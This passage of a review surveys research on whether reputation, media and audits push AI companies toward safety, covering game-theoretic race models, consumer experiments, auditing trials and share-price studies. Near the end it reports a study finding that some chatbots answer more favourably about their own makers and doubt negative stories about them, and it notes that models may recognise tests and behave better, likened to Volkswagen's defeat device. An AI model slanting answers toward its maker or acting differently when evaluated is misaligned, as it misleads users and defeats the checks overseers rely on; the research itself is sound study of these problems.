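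The result also depends on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the developers on networks. When every developer had the same number of competitors, little changed. When a few had very many competitors and most had few, unsafe development became much less common in both short and long races. They suggested that a regulator could therefore concentrate on a well-connected minority. Their networks had at least 100 developers, so the finding may apply better to the wider AI industry than to the few companies at the front.

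### Punishments, rewards and pledges

Developers can also influence each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers who give up some of their own speed to slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to collaborate with it. Others give up some speed to speed up a safe rival, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge.

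Where developers skip safety work against their common interest, punishment usually reduced unsafe conduct at least as much as reward did. It could help even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target. In the extreme case, a punisher and an unsafe rival halt each other completely, so neither wins the prize. The outcome then depends on how each kind of developer does against its own kind, and the safe ones do better if the risk of disaster is above the lower threshold. Rewards did better than punishment only when they set the giver back a lot but helped the receiver much more. Developers who gave rewards also stayed rare, because other safe developers accepted their help and gave none in return.

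When the risk of disaster was low, punishment that took little from the punisher but strongly affected its target suppressed risk-taking that would have raised the developers' average earnings. Rewards did not, so Han and colleagues thought them the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is. But their measure of welfare leaves out harm to outsiders, and for a technology that might do them great harm, punishing too little could be worse than punishing too much. They left "reputation and public image manipulation" for future work.

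A later model, in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), lets two developers pledge to be safe before they start racing. The pledge takes effect only if both sign. If one then breaks it, the other can slow it down at some loss to itself, or an outside institution can slow it down instead. A developer that declines to sign can be unsafe without punishment, but it gains no head start over safe developers who were willing to sign, because they then skip safety work too.

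When the risk of disaster was low, most developers declined to sign and took risks openly. At intermediate risk, the most common developers were those who signed, kept their word and punished cheats. When the risk was high, most were safe without signing anything. The option of signing reduced unsafe conduct in much of the range where punishment alone had worked poorly, without punishing developers who had promised nothing.

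Some developers signed and then cheated, and they could survive when punishing them slowed the punisher as much as it slowed them. Han and colleagues suggested damaging a cheat's public reputation as one solution. In their model, developers always know whether a partner has kept its word, and a willing partner can always punish a cheat. But AI companies usually assess their own compliance, so their rivals may not know when one has cheated.

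### Media as the source of exposure

In all these races, the researchers chose the exposure probability themselves. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines whether media could supply the exposure without government help. It begins with a case from May 2024, when Google's AI search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. A post about it spread on social media, news outlets picked it up, and Google adjusted the feature. The case shows that publicity can get a fault fixed, although anyone could see that this fault was ridiculous.

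Their model has a population of developers, who are safe or unsafe, and a population of users. In each encounter, a user decides whether to adopt one developer's product. Users can follow four strategies:

- They use every product.
- They use none.
- They follow accurate media, which investigate developers and judge them correctly with probability q. The user bears the cost of this.
- They follow useless media, which cost nothing and are right half the time.

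For their main results, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues assumed that a developer earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product, and that safety work costs it 0.1 whether or not the user does. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Accurate media cost the user 0.1 and are right 90% of the time. The average payoffs are then:

| User's strategy | User meets safe developer | User meets unsafe developer | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
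|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses everything | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Uses nothing | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Follows useless media | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Follows accurate media | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

A safe developer earns more than an unsafe one only when the user follows accurate media. With any other user, the unsafe developer earns 0.1 more, the amount it saves on safety work.

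If all users follow accurate media, a safe developer sells to the fraction q of them that the media inform correctly, and an unsafe developer sells to the fraction 1 − q that the media misinform. The extra sales from being safe are worth (2q − 1) times the developer's benefit from adoption, so safety is profitable if this exceeds the cost of the safety work. With a benefit of 0.4 and a cost of 0.1, q must exceed 0.625. As with Shapiro's quality premium, the sales a developer would lose by cheating must be worth more than the money it would save.

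If only some users follow accurate media, the extra sales shrink in proportion. At 90% accuracy, safety is profitable if at least 31% of users follow the media. This minority can also protect users who never read the news, because a developer in this model has to choose one level of safety for all users.

### Why attention lapses

Those users will keep paying for accurate media only if it is worth the price, and it stops being worth it once enough developers are safe. Let y be the share of developers who are safe. Compared with using every product, following accurate media saves a user from 90% of unsafe products, for an average gain of 0.72(1 − y). It also leads the user to reject 10% of safe products, for an average loss of 0.04y, and the media cost 0.1. The gain exceeds the loss and the price combined only while y is below about 82%. Above that, users do better to trust every developer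 and not pay for media.

Users also stop following accurate media when too few developers are safe. A user who avoids AI altogether has a payoff of zero, and following accurate media beats this only if more than about 41% of developers are safe. Below that share, users find too few good products to make up for what they pay for warnings and what they lose when the media are occasionally wrong.

Careful users can keep developers acting safely only between the extremes of full trust and no use. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that full safety combined with full trust is never stable if safety work costs anything, because a developer whose users trust every developer does better by skipping it. The opposite state, in which all developers are unsafe and nobody uses their products, is always stable at realistic parameter values, because a lone safe developer would pay for safety work and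 find no customers.

The simulations often cycled instead of settling. Users turned to accurate media, developers became safe, and users then began to trust every developer without checking. Unsafe developers exploited this trust, which made accurate media worth paying for again. Users of accurate media never disappeared in these cycles, but they did not dominate either.

The population's starting mix could determine whether it cycled or collapsed. In two runs with a higher cost of safety work (0.2) and a lower cost of media (0.05), a population that began with 50% safe developers kept cycling, while one that began with 45% ended with no safe developers and no users. At those values, developers do better by being safe only if nearly two-thirds of users follow accurate media. When users start out evenly divided among the four strategies, developers drift towards unsafe conduct until enough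 users follow accurate media. In the run that began with 45%, developers drifted too far for the population to recover before that happened.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues then returned to their main values and tried 1,172,286 different starting mixtures, of which 38.6% collapsed into unsafe development. The average "cooperation rate" across all the mixtures was 0.54. This rate is the average of the share of developers who are safe and the share of users who adopt what they are offered, so a user who adopts an unsafe product counts as cooperating. If every developer were unsafe and every user trusted them blindly, the rate would be 0.5.

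A collapse isn't always permanent. In simulations with 100 users and 50 developers who sometimes tried a new strategy at random, populations that started with no safe developers and no willing users regularly reached high levels of cooperation. This is encouraging if an AI company that loses the public's trust can try being careful without risking much, but less so if the collapse follows an irreversible accident.

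These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody measured what safety work costs AI developers relative to their sales or what users lose from an unsafe product, and real industries don't start from a random mixture of strategies. The direction of the effects is more believable than their size. In simulations that started from an even mixture of strategies, cooperation broke down once safety work cost more than about 0.25 or accurate media cost more than about 0.35. When either cost was high, the media had to be more accurate to prevent this breakdown.

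### Harm to strangers and biased media

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that unsafe AI harms its own users. If it harmed only other people, a selfish user would do best by using every AI system and never paying for accurate media, so developers would have no reason to be safe, however good the journalism was. The model may therefore apply to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or leaks private conversations, but it can't be used to show that press coverage would prevent a catastrophe that mostly harms people who aren't customers.

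Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also left out bias. The media in their model make honest mistakes, equally often about safe and unsafe developers, while real commentators may be enthusiasts or critics of AI whatever a company does. Each user in the model also listens to only one source, whereas real users hear several that disagree and have to work out which to believe.

### Safety-washing as a loss of accuracy

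Correia da Fonseca and colleagues don't discuss safety-washing, but one can interpret it in their model as anything a company does that lowers q. A company might give journalists a tour of its safety team, publish only the tests it passed, or describe its policy so vaguely that nobody can say whether it has broken it. With their other main values unchanged, a fall in accuracy has these effects:

| Accuracy of the media (q) | Share of users who must follow them for safety to pay | Share of safe developers at which users gain most by following them |
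|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 31% | 41% to 82% |
| 0.8 | 42% | 54% to 75% |
| 0.7 | 63% | 65% to 68% |

When media are less accurate, more people must follow them to influence developers, but people have less reason to do so. Below an accuracy of about 0.69, no user gains by paying for media, whatever share of developers is safe. Below 0.625, developers would not respond to coverage even if everybody followed it. If safety-washing made media less accurate, they could therefore lose their audience while still accurate enough to influence developers.

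These figures probably overstate the damage, because lowering q also makes the media wrongly accuse safe developers more often, whereas safety-washing mainly helps unsafe developers pass as safe. If the media's accuracy fell to 0.7 for unsafe developers but stayed at 0.9 for safe ones, following the media would still be the best choice when between 57% and 77% of developers were safe. But safety-washing may also make investigations more expensive, which would narrow the range again.

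### Who pays for the investigation

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues assumed that accurate media exist and that users only have to pay for them. An earlier paper by many of the same researchers, *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), treats commentators as players with their own interests. Commentators can either pay to investigate, which guarantees a correct recommendation, or guess. They gain reputation when right and lose it when wrong.

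A commentator does better by investigating than by guessing only if the cost of investigating is less than the sum of the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong, multiplied by the share of users who listen and the chance that a guess would be wrong. If everybody listens and a guess is right half the time, the reward and penalty together must be more than twice the cost. Balabanova and colleagues found that when the reward and penalty were both small, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. Accurate coverage of AI companies therefore depends on commentators' reputations, which have the same weakness as the companies' own, because a reader who can't tell whether an AI model is safe may never learn whether an article about it was right.

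Balabanova and colleagues also included regulators, who could do their job properly or save the expense. When commentators investigated developers well, developers became safe and regulators stopped making an effort, because there was little left to catch. Nobody would then be checking developers if the journalism later declined. When commentators investigated the regulators instead, effective regulation remained necessary. The researchers also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles in single-round games. The simulated commentators investigated when the reward for accuracy was high enough, and simulated developers under investigation were mostly safe. Since the prompt listed every possible outcome with its payoffs, these runs are weak evidence about how newspapers or companies would behave.

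*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) found a similar trap for private regulators. In its version of the AI race, a government requires companies to hire a private regulator, and companies see how good the regulator's tests are before deciding whether to be safe. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, a regulator that invests in good tests deters companies from being unsafe, catches nobody and earns nothing, so it stops investing. Bova and colleagues proposed paying regulators by default and withholding payment when they miss unsafe conduct they should have detected. This requires a government that can find out what the regulators missed.

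Investigative journalists may resemble the regulators who are paid for each unsafe company they catch, since an article reporting that a company kept its promises probably attracts fewer readers than a scandal does. Unlike journalists, the regulators in this model also slow an unsafe company's development when they catch it, so the company may lose the final prize as well as its customers. This gives exposure some deterrent effect even in a short race, where losing customers alone would not deter a company that expected to win.

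## Controlled experiments with people, auditors and AI models

The models of AI races assume that developers copy whatever conduct earns the most, but real people may not. Researchers can test this by paying people to take part in a simulated race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, matched people online in pairs and told each to act for a company competing for "technological supremacy". The payoffs for each round come from Han's race models, with no chance of exposure.

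### How people behave in a race

In each round, the two players each chose either a safe action, which moved them one step forward, or an unsafe one, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

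Unsafe play could also lead to a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. A player who acted unsafely in every round and won had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group. Acting unsafely half the time halved that chance. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's taste for gambling would predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. Their main analysis covers 338 people, who chose the unsafe option 56% of the time at both levels of risk.

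The higher risk may have deterred nobody because a single unsafe choice raises a player's expected earnings considerably in either version. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average under these rules, and the rival is always safe. A player who is also always safe gets half the prize and earns 59 units. A player who acts unsafely just once wins the whole prize and runs a setback risk of only 10%, even when the maximum is 90%, so this player earns about 99 units on average. With a maximum of 60%, the average is 103 units.

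The group with a maximum risk of 10% played unsafely 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups was just large enough to be statistically significant. But the researchers added this group months after recruiting the other two, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the others. The difference is not significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

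The rival's last move did predict unsafe play. In one regression, the odds that a player acted unsafely were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. This analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers thought of it after their predictions had failed. In another regression, which allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

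The evidence that players who fall behind act less safely is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just acted safely, the one who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this result was significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just acted unsafely against a safe rival, however, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to act unsafely again. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that none of these associations establishes a cause, because each choice depends on everything both players did before.

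The game had no customers, journalists or regulators, so it didn't test whether reputation makes people safer. It does give some evidence about visibility without an audience, because players saw each other's choices and accumulated risk after every round and still acted unsafely more than half the time. If AI companies also respond to a rival's shortcut by taking their own, publicity about a careless company might drive away its customers, but careful companies would also learn from it that they are losing ground. Which effect is larger would depend on how strongly customers react.

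### What buyers do with a safety label

Several recent experiments have tested how buyers react to evidence that an AI product is safe or trustworthy. For *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) invented a certificate for "trustworthy AI" and an AI system, MyJob, that decides which job applicants get an interview. They showed the certificate to a random half of 128 people. Those who saw it were 1.1 points more willing to use the system, on a seven-point scale, than those who didn't. In a second experiment with 232 people, a plain certificate raised willingness by 2.2 points, and one that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5.

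These are large effects, but the researchers found the participants through social media and direct messages. A third experiment used 846 people chosen to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, and the effect was smaller. Each person rated two AI systems, and for half of them, one of the two had a certificate. The average scores, from 1 to 7, were:

| | Trust in the system's competence | Intention to use it |
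|---|---|---|
| Certified system | 5.06 | 4.04 |
| Same system without the certificate | 4.27 | 3.40 |
| Another uncertified system, rated by people who also rated a certified one | 3.92 | 3.03 |
| Another uncertified system, rated by people who did not | 4.21 | 3.32 |

The certificate made people about 0.6 points more willing to use the system that had it, and 0.3 points less willing to use the one that didn't. An AI company would therefore have a reason to get certified if its rivals did, even if it expected no direct benefit.

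But the certificate was the only thing about the system that changed, so a careless company certified by a lenient organisation would presumably gain just as much as a careful company certified by a strict one. The certificate also had about the same effect for systems that judged job and university applications, where more was at stake, as for systems that recommended music and television series.

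Graded labels give buyers more information than a certificate that a product either has or lacks. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) asked 100 German speakers to rate fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some of which had a green, yellow or red label. Compared with a red label, a green one increased people's trust, their intention to use the product and the price they said they would pay. Products with no label got about the same ratings as those with a yellow label.

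A company that expects a red light therefore does better with no label. Companies in Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing keep quiet for a similar reason, since investors give a silent company some benefit of the doubt. Pfeuffer concludes that the law should make such labels compulsory.

The labels didn't change what people thought of the brand. This may not hold for real AI companies, because the brands were fictitious and participants saw each one with its label only once, which is rarely enough to change an opinion. If it does, a good safety rating would help to sell the rated product but would do little for its maker's reputation. Advertising slogans such as "Listens. Thinks things through" had no effect on anything Pfeuffer measured. These slogans promised a useful product, so the result doesn't show whether people ignore empty claims about safety.

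### Stated preferences and real money

People can say in a survey that they would pay for safety without having to pay. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had 610 people make choices that affected their pay. Participants could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins or one personalised by an AI system and worth 35, with 50 coins worth a dollar. To use the AI, they had to share personal data that might leak to a seller, who would then charge them 30 coins more. In a comparison group, AI users risked the same charge, but a lottery decided who paid it and no data leaked.

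When participants knew the chance of the extra charge was 30%, about half used the AI, whether the charge came from a leak or a lottery. Other participants knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%. Of these, 56% used the AI when the charge came from a lottery, 42% when their answers about money and risk might leak, and 34% when their age, gender and income might leak. The risk of a leak seems to have deterred people only when they didn't know how likely it was. An AI company might therefore win customers by publishing a precise estimate of a risk, as long as customers believed it.

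Participants then bid for a label that would protect them from leaks in a second round. In theory, people who had avoided the AI should have bid 15 coins (30 cents), the extra value of the personalised basket, and people who had used it should have bid less. The average bid was higher than the theory predicts, which Erlei and colleagues interpret as strong demand for trustworthy information about privacy. However, participants could bid anything from 0 to 30 coins, so random bids would also have averaged 15, more than the theory predicts for people who had used the AI. The experiment is better evidence that people will pay something for a reliable label than of how much they will pay.

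Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical subscriptions with different prices and features. Their choices implied that they would pay these amounts:

- $11.20 a month to stop people from reviewing their conversations
- $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers
- $2.97 a month to stop the company from training its models on their conversations

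More than 80% of these users said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. The concerned users who had never paid may still have been sincere, because they may never have seen an affordable plan that offered what they wanted.

Zou, who works at the company Profound, blames a lack of knowledge more than a lack of interest. Users who knew their assistant's training policy had adopted, on average, 0.34 more of five privacy tools than similar users who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more tools. But the knowledge may not have caused the behaviour, since people who already want to protect their data have more reason to look up the policy.

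The same survey suggests that a company's reputation for safety may not reach many people who don't use its products. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, but among people who had heard of Claude and didn't use it, 41% put it among the three assistants they trusted most. The equivalent figures were 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Google's Gemini. Among Claude users, the figure was 76%. They may have come to trust Claude by using it, or chosen it because they already trusted it. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish these explanations.

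These experiments leave two large gaps. First, none tested whether people can tell a true safety claim from a false one. The certificates and traffic lights were fictitious, and the label that people bid for was accurate by design, so a sceptical buyer had no false claim to detect. Second, most of the protections that researchers priced were for the buyer, so the amounts don't show what anyone would pay to prevent harm to third parties.

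### Who pays the auditor

If buyers trust a certificate they can't check, they depend on whoever awards it. The best experiment on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required heavily polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

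For those factories, they made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

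The factories also polluted less than those under the old system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. The dirtiest ones made the largest cuts. The drop in pollution matters more for AI than the improvement in the reports. Real companies in Gujarat spent money to change their conduct because someone was more likely to find out about it, whereas the other experiments in this section measure what people say or how they play a game for small sums.

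Factories want reports that show they comply, so an auditor who depends on them for work will lose clients to more lenient competitors if it becomes known for strictness. An honest auditor also can't match the price of one who invents the numbers, because careful measurements cost money. When a central fund pays auditors and the factories no longer choose them, an auditor doesn't lose business by submitting an unfavorable report. Back-checks of the auditor's work then make false reports risky.

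Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so incentives explain the false reports better than the auditors' character does. But because the researchers changed several things together, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Without back-checks, auditors paid from a central fund might have been independent but put little effort into their audits.

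AI companies that choose and pay their own safety evaluators create a similar conflict of interest, but the solution might be harder to apply to them. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, whereas most dangers from AI have no agreed measure. Gujarat's factories also answered to a regulator that could close them, and more honest reports might achieve less if only customers read them.

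### Chatbots that discuss their own makers

Few people will read an auditor's report on an AI company, but many will ask a chatbot about a news story. This gives AI companies an unusual advantage, because some of those people will ask a chatbot that the company itself made. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) examines whether chatbots are lenient toward the companies that made them.

The researchers collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the New York Times and the technology forum Hacker News, and gave them to 21 models, three from each company. The 25 prompt templates included some that asked whether a story was accurate and one that asked whether the user should change how they dealt with the company. Other language models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company, based on its wording, content and omissions.

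A simple average of these scores would be misleading, because one company's scandals may have been milder than another's and some models may give more favourable answers about every company. Finke and Casper therefore estimated how favourable an answer should be given the model, the story, the template and the scoring model. They define partiality as the extra favourability in the answers of a company's models when the story is about that company.

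Suppose, for example, that xAI's models give answers that average 3.2 for stories about xAI and 3.0 for stories about other companies. Everyone else's models average 2.6 for the stories about xAI and 3.0 for the rest, so the xAI stories are evidently worse than most. xAI's models are 0.2 points kinder to xAI than to others, when they ought to be 0.4 points harsher, which makes a difference of 0.6. The largest possible difference on this scale is 4 points, so the partiality is 0.6 divided by 4, or 0.15. A score of 1 would mean that a model was always as favourable as possible to its maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else. The actual results were:

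| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The evidence of partiality is very strong for the first four companies and absent for the other three. The effects are modest, at about 0.6 points on the five-point scale for xAI and about 0.14 for OpenAI. A user would be unlikely to notice the smaller effects in a single conversation, but a company's models hold an enormous number of conversations, and they all lean the same way.

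Models can protect their makers by questioning whether a news story is real. A keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models did this in 22% of their answers about Anthropic, but only 9% of their answers about other companies. Only two models, both made by Anthropic, sometimes warned users about their conflict of interest. Because of this conflict, Claude Opus 4.7 declined in one answer to say whether the user should boycott Anthropic.

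Finke and Casper offer three explanations, more than one of which could be true:

- The company trained or instructed its models to protect its reputation.
- The company caused the partiality without meaning to, for example by training models on its employees' writing, which may be unusually positive about their employer.
- The model developed the tendency by itself, because protecting its maker helps it to achieve some other goal.

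The experiment measured only what the models wrote, so it can't show which explanation is right or that any company intended the results. In support of the first explanation, the paper quotes the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and asks it to be careful about causing "reputational, legal, political, or financial harms to Anthropic". But the passage is about harm caused by Claude's own actions and doesn't include an instruction to defend the company against bad press. A model might generalise from one to the other, but that would fit the second explanation better.

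Another limitation is that some of the models may have recognised that they were being tested, and they might behave differently with ordinary users. Anthropic's models occasionally wrote that someone might be testing whether they would accept a false story. The researchers also had few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba. But they found no sign that the scoring models favoured their own makers, and the results barely changed when they adjusted for whether a story was too recent for a model to have learned about it in training.

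The study also didn't measure whether these answers change anyone's opinion of a company. If they do, they make it harder for outsiders to judge AI companies correctly, much as less accurate media do in the model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues. Users can partly protect themselves by asking the same question of a model from a company not involved in the story. But if the two answers differ, the partiality score can't show which is closer to the truth, because it measures only whether a model treats its maker differently from other companies.

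## Share-price studies of companies caught causing harm

Investors risk much more money on their opinion of a company than people in experiments, who risk a few dollars at most. When a scandal breaks, investors buy or sell shares according to how much they expect it to cost the company. Since the 1980s, economists have used share prices to estimate how much a company loses when its reputation suffers.

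### From a falling price to a reputational penalty

Economists call the method an event study. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, describe a typical one. The researcher first uses past data to estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market and the company's industry. This gives an expected return for the day of the news. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one:

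abnormal return = R − (α + βM)

Here R is the return on the company's shares that day and M is the return on the market. The researcher estimates α and β from earlier data, often covering about a year.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and its shares usually move by 1.5% when the market moves by 1%. Newspapers report that its product has injured customers. The market falls by 2% that day and the company's shares fall by 11%. The expected return is −3%, so the abnormal return is −8%, or a loss of $8 billion. If investors expect the company to pay $1 billion in fines, $1.5 billion in damages and $0.5 billion for repairs, the reputational penalty is the remaining $5 billion.

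The reputational penalty is the loss that remains after the other figures are subtracted, so any error in those figures changes it. It will be too large if investors expect bigger fines than the company eventually pays, and too small if the news leaked a week earlier. It can also include lost profits that have nothing to do with reputation. An AI company that has to withdraw a dangerous model loses the revenue from that model even if nobody thinks worse of the company.

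### When the victims do business with the company

Accounting fraud harms investors, whom a company needs for capital. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out. For 384 of them, Karpoff and colleagues had enough data to split up the total loss of $152.5 billion:

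- Fines and shareholder lawsuits accounted for 8.8%.
- Another 24.5% was a correction, because the false accounts had made the shares too expensive in the first place.
- The remaining 66.6%, about 7.5 times the legal penalties, was their estimate of lost reputation.

This remainder is somewhat broader than the reputational penalty, since it includes managers' time and the cost of new internal controls. But the companies that relied more on trust, as opposed to enforceable contracts, lost more. This fits Klein and Leffler's theory, in which a cheating company loses its future profits from customers who trusted it.

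A large penalty may be a weak deterrent if few offenders are caught. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the fraud came out. Karpoff and colleagues compared the number of prosecutions with the number of companies that corrected their accounts, and very roughly estimated that the authorities caught 40% of offenders. At that rate, the expected extra loss is $1.23 per dollar of inflation. *Financial Crime and Punishment* (de Batz and Kočenda, 2023) cites a more recent estimate that the authorities catch and punish only 3.5%, which would reduce the expected extra loss to 11 cents.

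American scandals unfold over years of leaks, charges and lawsuits, so it is hard to tell how much any one announcement lowered the share price. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoids this problem by using British cases from 2001 to early 2011. British regulators at the time usually said nothing until they had finished an investigation, then published the offence and the penalty together. Private lawsuits rarely followed. Armour and colleagues had 40 cases left after removing those where the news had leaked or other events could have moved the price.

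They compared 26 cases in which the company had wronged its customers or investors with 14 in which it had wronged third parties. The average results, as percentages of the company's market value, were:

| | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0 |
| Change in value left after subtracting these payments | −2.31 | +0.43 |

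Armour and colleagues summarise their result as a reputational loss nearly nine times the size of the fines across all 40 cases. The loss was about five times the fines and compensation combined. They also checked whether this loss was simply the profit companies would no longer make from practices they had to stop. Offences that had clearly raised profits, such as selling customers unsuitable products, did not lead to larger losses than offences that hadn't.

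These estimates are probably too high, because journals prefer striking results. De Batz and Kočenda combined 480 estimates from 111 studies of financial crimes. The average published fall in price was 4.8% over the days studied, but only 2.1% after they corrected for this publication bias. The correction reduced the average fall per day from 1.8% to 0.5%. It doesn't change the size of the fines, so reputation must account for a smaller share of the loss.

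### When the victims are strangers

In the British cases, companies that harmed third parties did not lose share value on average, even though their fines were larger. The average gain of 0.43% is not statistically significant, and 14 cases are too few to rule out an average loss of around 2%. Half of these cases were failures to report transactions properly to the regulator, so investors may have been unconcerned because the offences were dull rather than because the victims were third parties.

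Pollution is a better test, since it can seriously harm people who never do business with the polluter. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' shares fell significantly, but by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first report of an allegation reduced a company's value by 1.69% on average.

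Fines, damages and clean-up costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value in the 148 cases with data on penalties, while its shares lost only 0.62%. Investors probably already knew about some of these cases or underestimated the costs, which is a likelier explanation than polluting having improved a company's reputation. After excluding cases that newspapers first reported when the company settled, the researchers attributed 20.5% of the loss to reputation, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The equivalent figure for accounting fraud was 66.6%.

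*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and confirmed its results. It also examined more recent violations and found smaller falls in share price and, again, an insignificant average reputational penalty. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the replication is not fully independent.

Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, studied news about American companies between 1980 and 2009 and found that share prices fell significantly when a company harmed the environment and rose when it behaved responsibly. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly also found that prices fell, so the dispute is over the reason. A fall in price can't show that customers or investors cared about the victims unless one first subtracts what the company will have to pay. The rises are harder to explain by fines, although investors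 may have expected energy savings or less trouble with regulators.

### Recalls, crashes and stolen data

Studies of unsafe products mostly fit the same pattern, with some disagreement about the amounts. In 1985 the economists Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman reported that shareholders lost far more from drug and car recalls than the recalls themselves cost, and that competitors' shares fell too. Three years later, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly corrected errors in the car recall data and found little evidence that recalls hurt the carmakers' shares. Recalls are also an ambiguous signal, because a company that recalls a product promptly may be more careful than one that waits.

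Air crashes are less ambiguous. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney reported in 1989 that an airline's shares fell significantly after a crash that was its own fault, but not after one that wasn't. They attributed part of the loss to higher insurance premiums and the rest to damage to the airline's reputation. Passengers are customers with an obvious reason to avoid a dangerous airline. Official investigators also examine the wreckage and publish their findings, which helps investors assign blame, but few AI incidents are investigated this way.

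Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues (2021) studied cyberattacks on listed American companies and found that shares fell when the attackers took customers' personal financial information, but not significantly when they didn't. Shareholders' losses were much larger than the direct costs of the attacks. Sales also grew more slowly afterwards at large companies and retailers, so customers seem to have changed their behaviour as investors expected. The companies cut their chief executives' bonuses and strengthened their risk management. Most event studies measure only share prices, so this is unusually good evidence that companies also change how they work after a costly failure.

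### Volkswagen's diesel engines

In September 2015 the United States Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing a "defeat device" in its diesel cars. The software detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on so the car would pass. During normal driving it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Official laboratory tests missed this for years. University researchers discovered it by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

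An AI model can similarly recognise a test and behave better than it does with customers, even if the developer never intended it. A safety certificate based on a predictable test would then be poor evidence of safety.

Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value, or roughly €25 billion, in two trading days after its emissions scandal broke. The scandal went on to cost the company more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs, so investors who foresaw that bill had enough reason to sell even if they expected no damage to its reputation. The scandal harmed Volkswagen's own customers as well as people who breathed the fumes, because customers had paid extra for a clean car and were left with one that was harder to sell.

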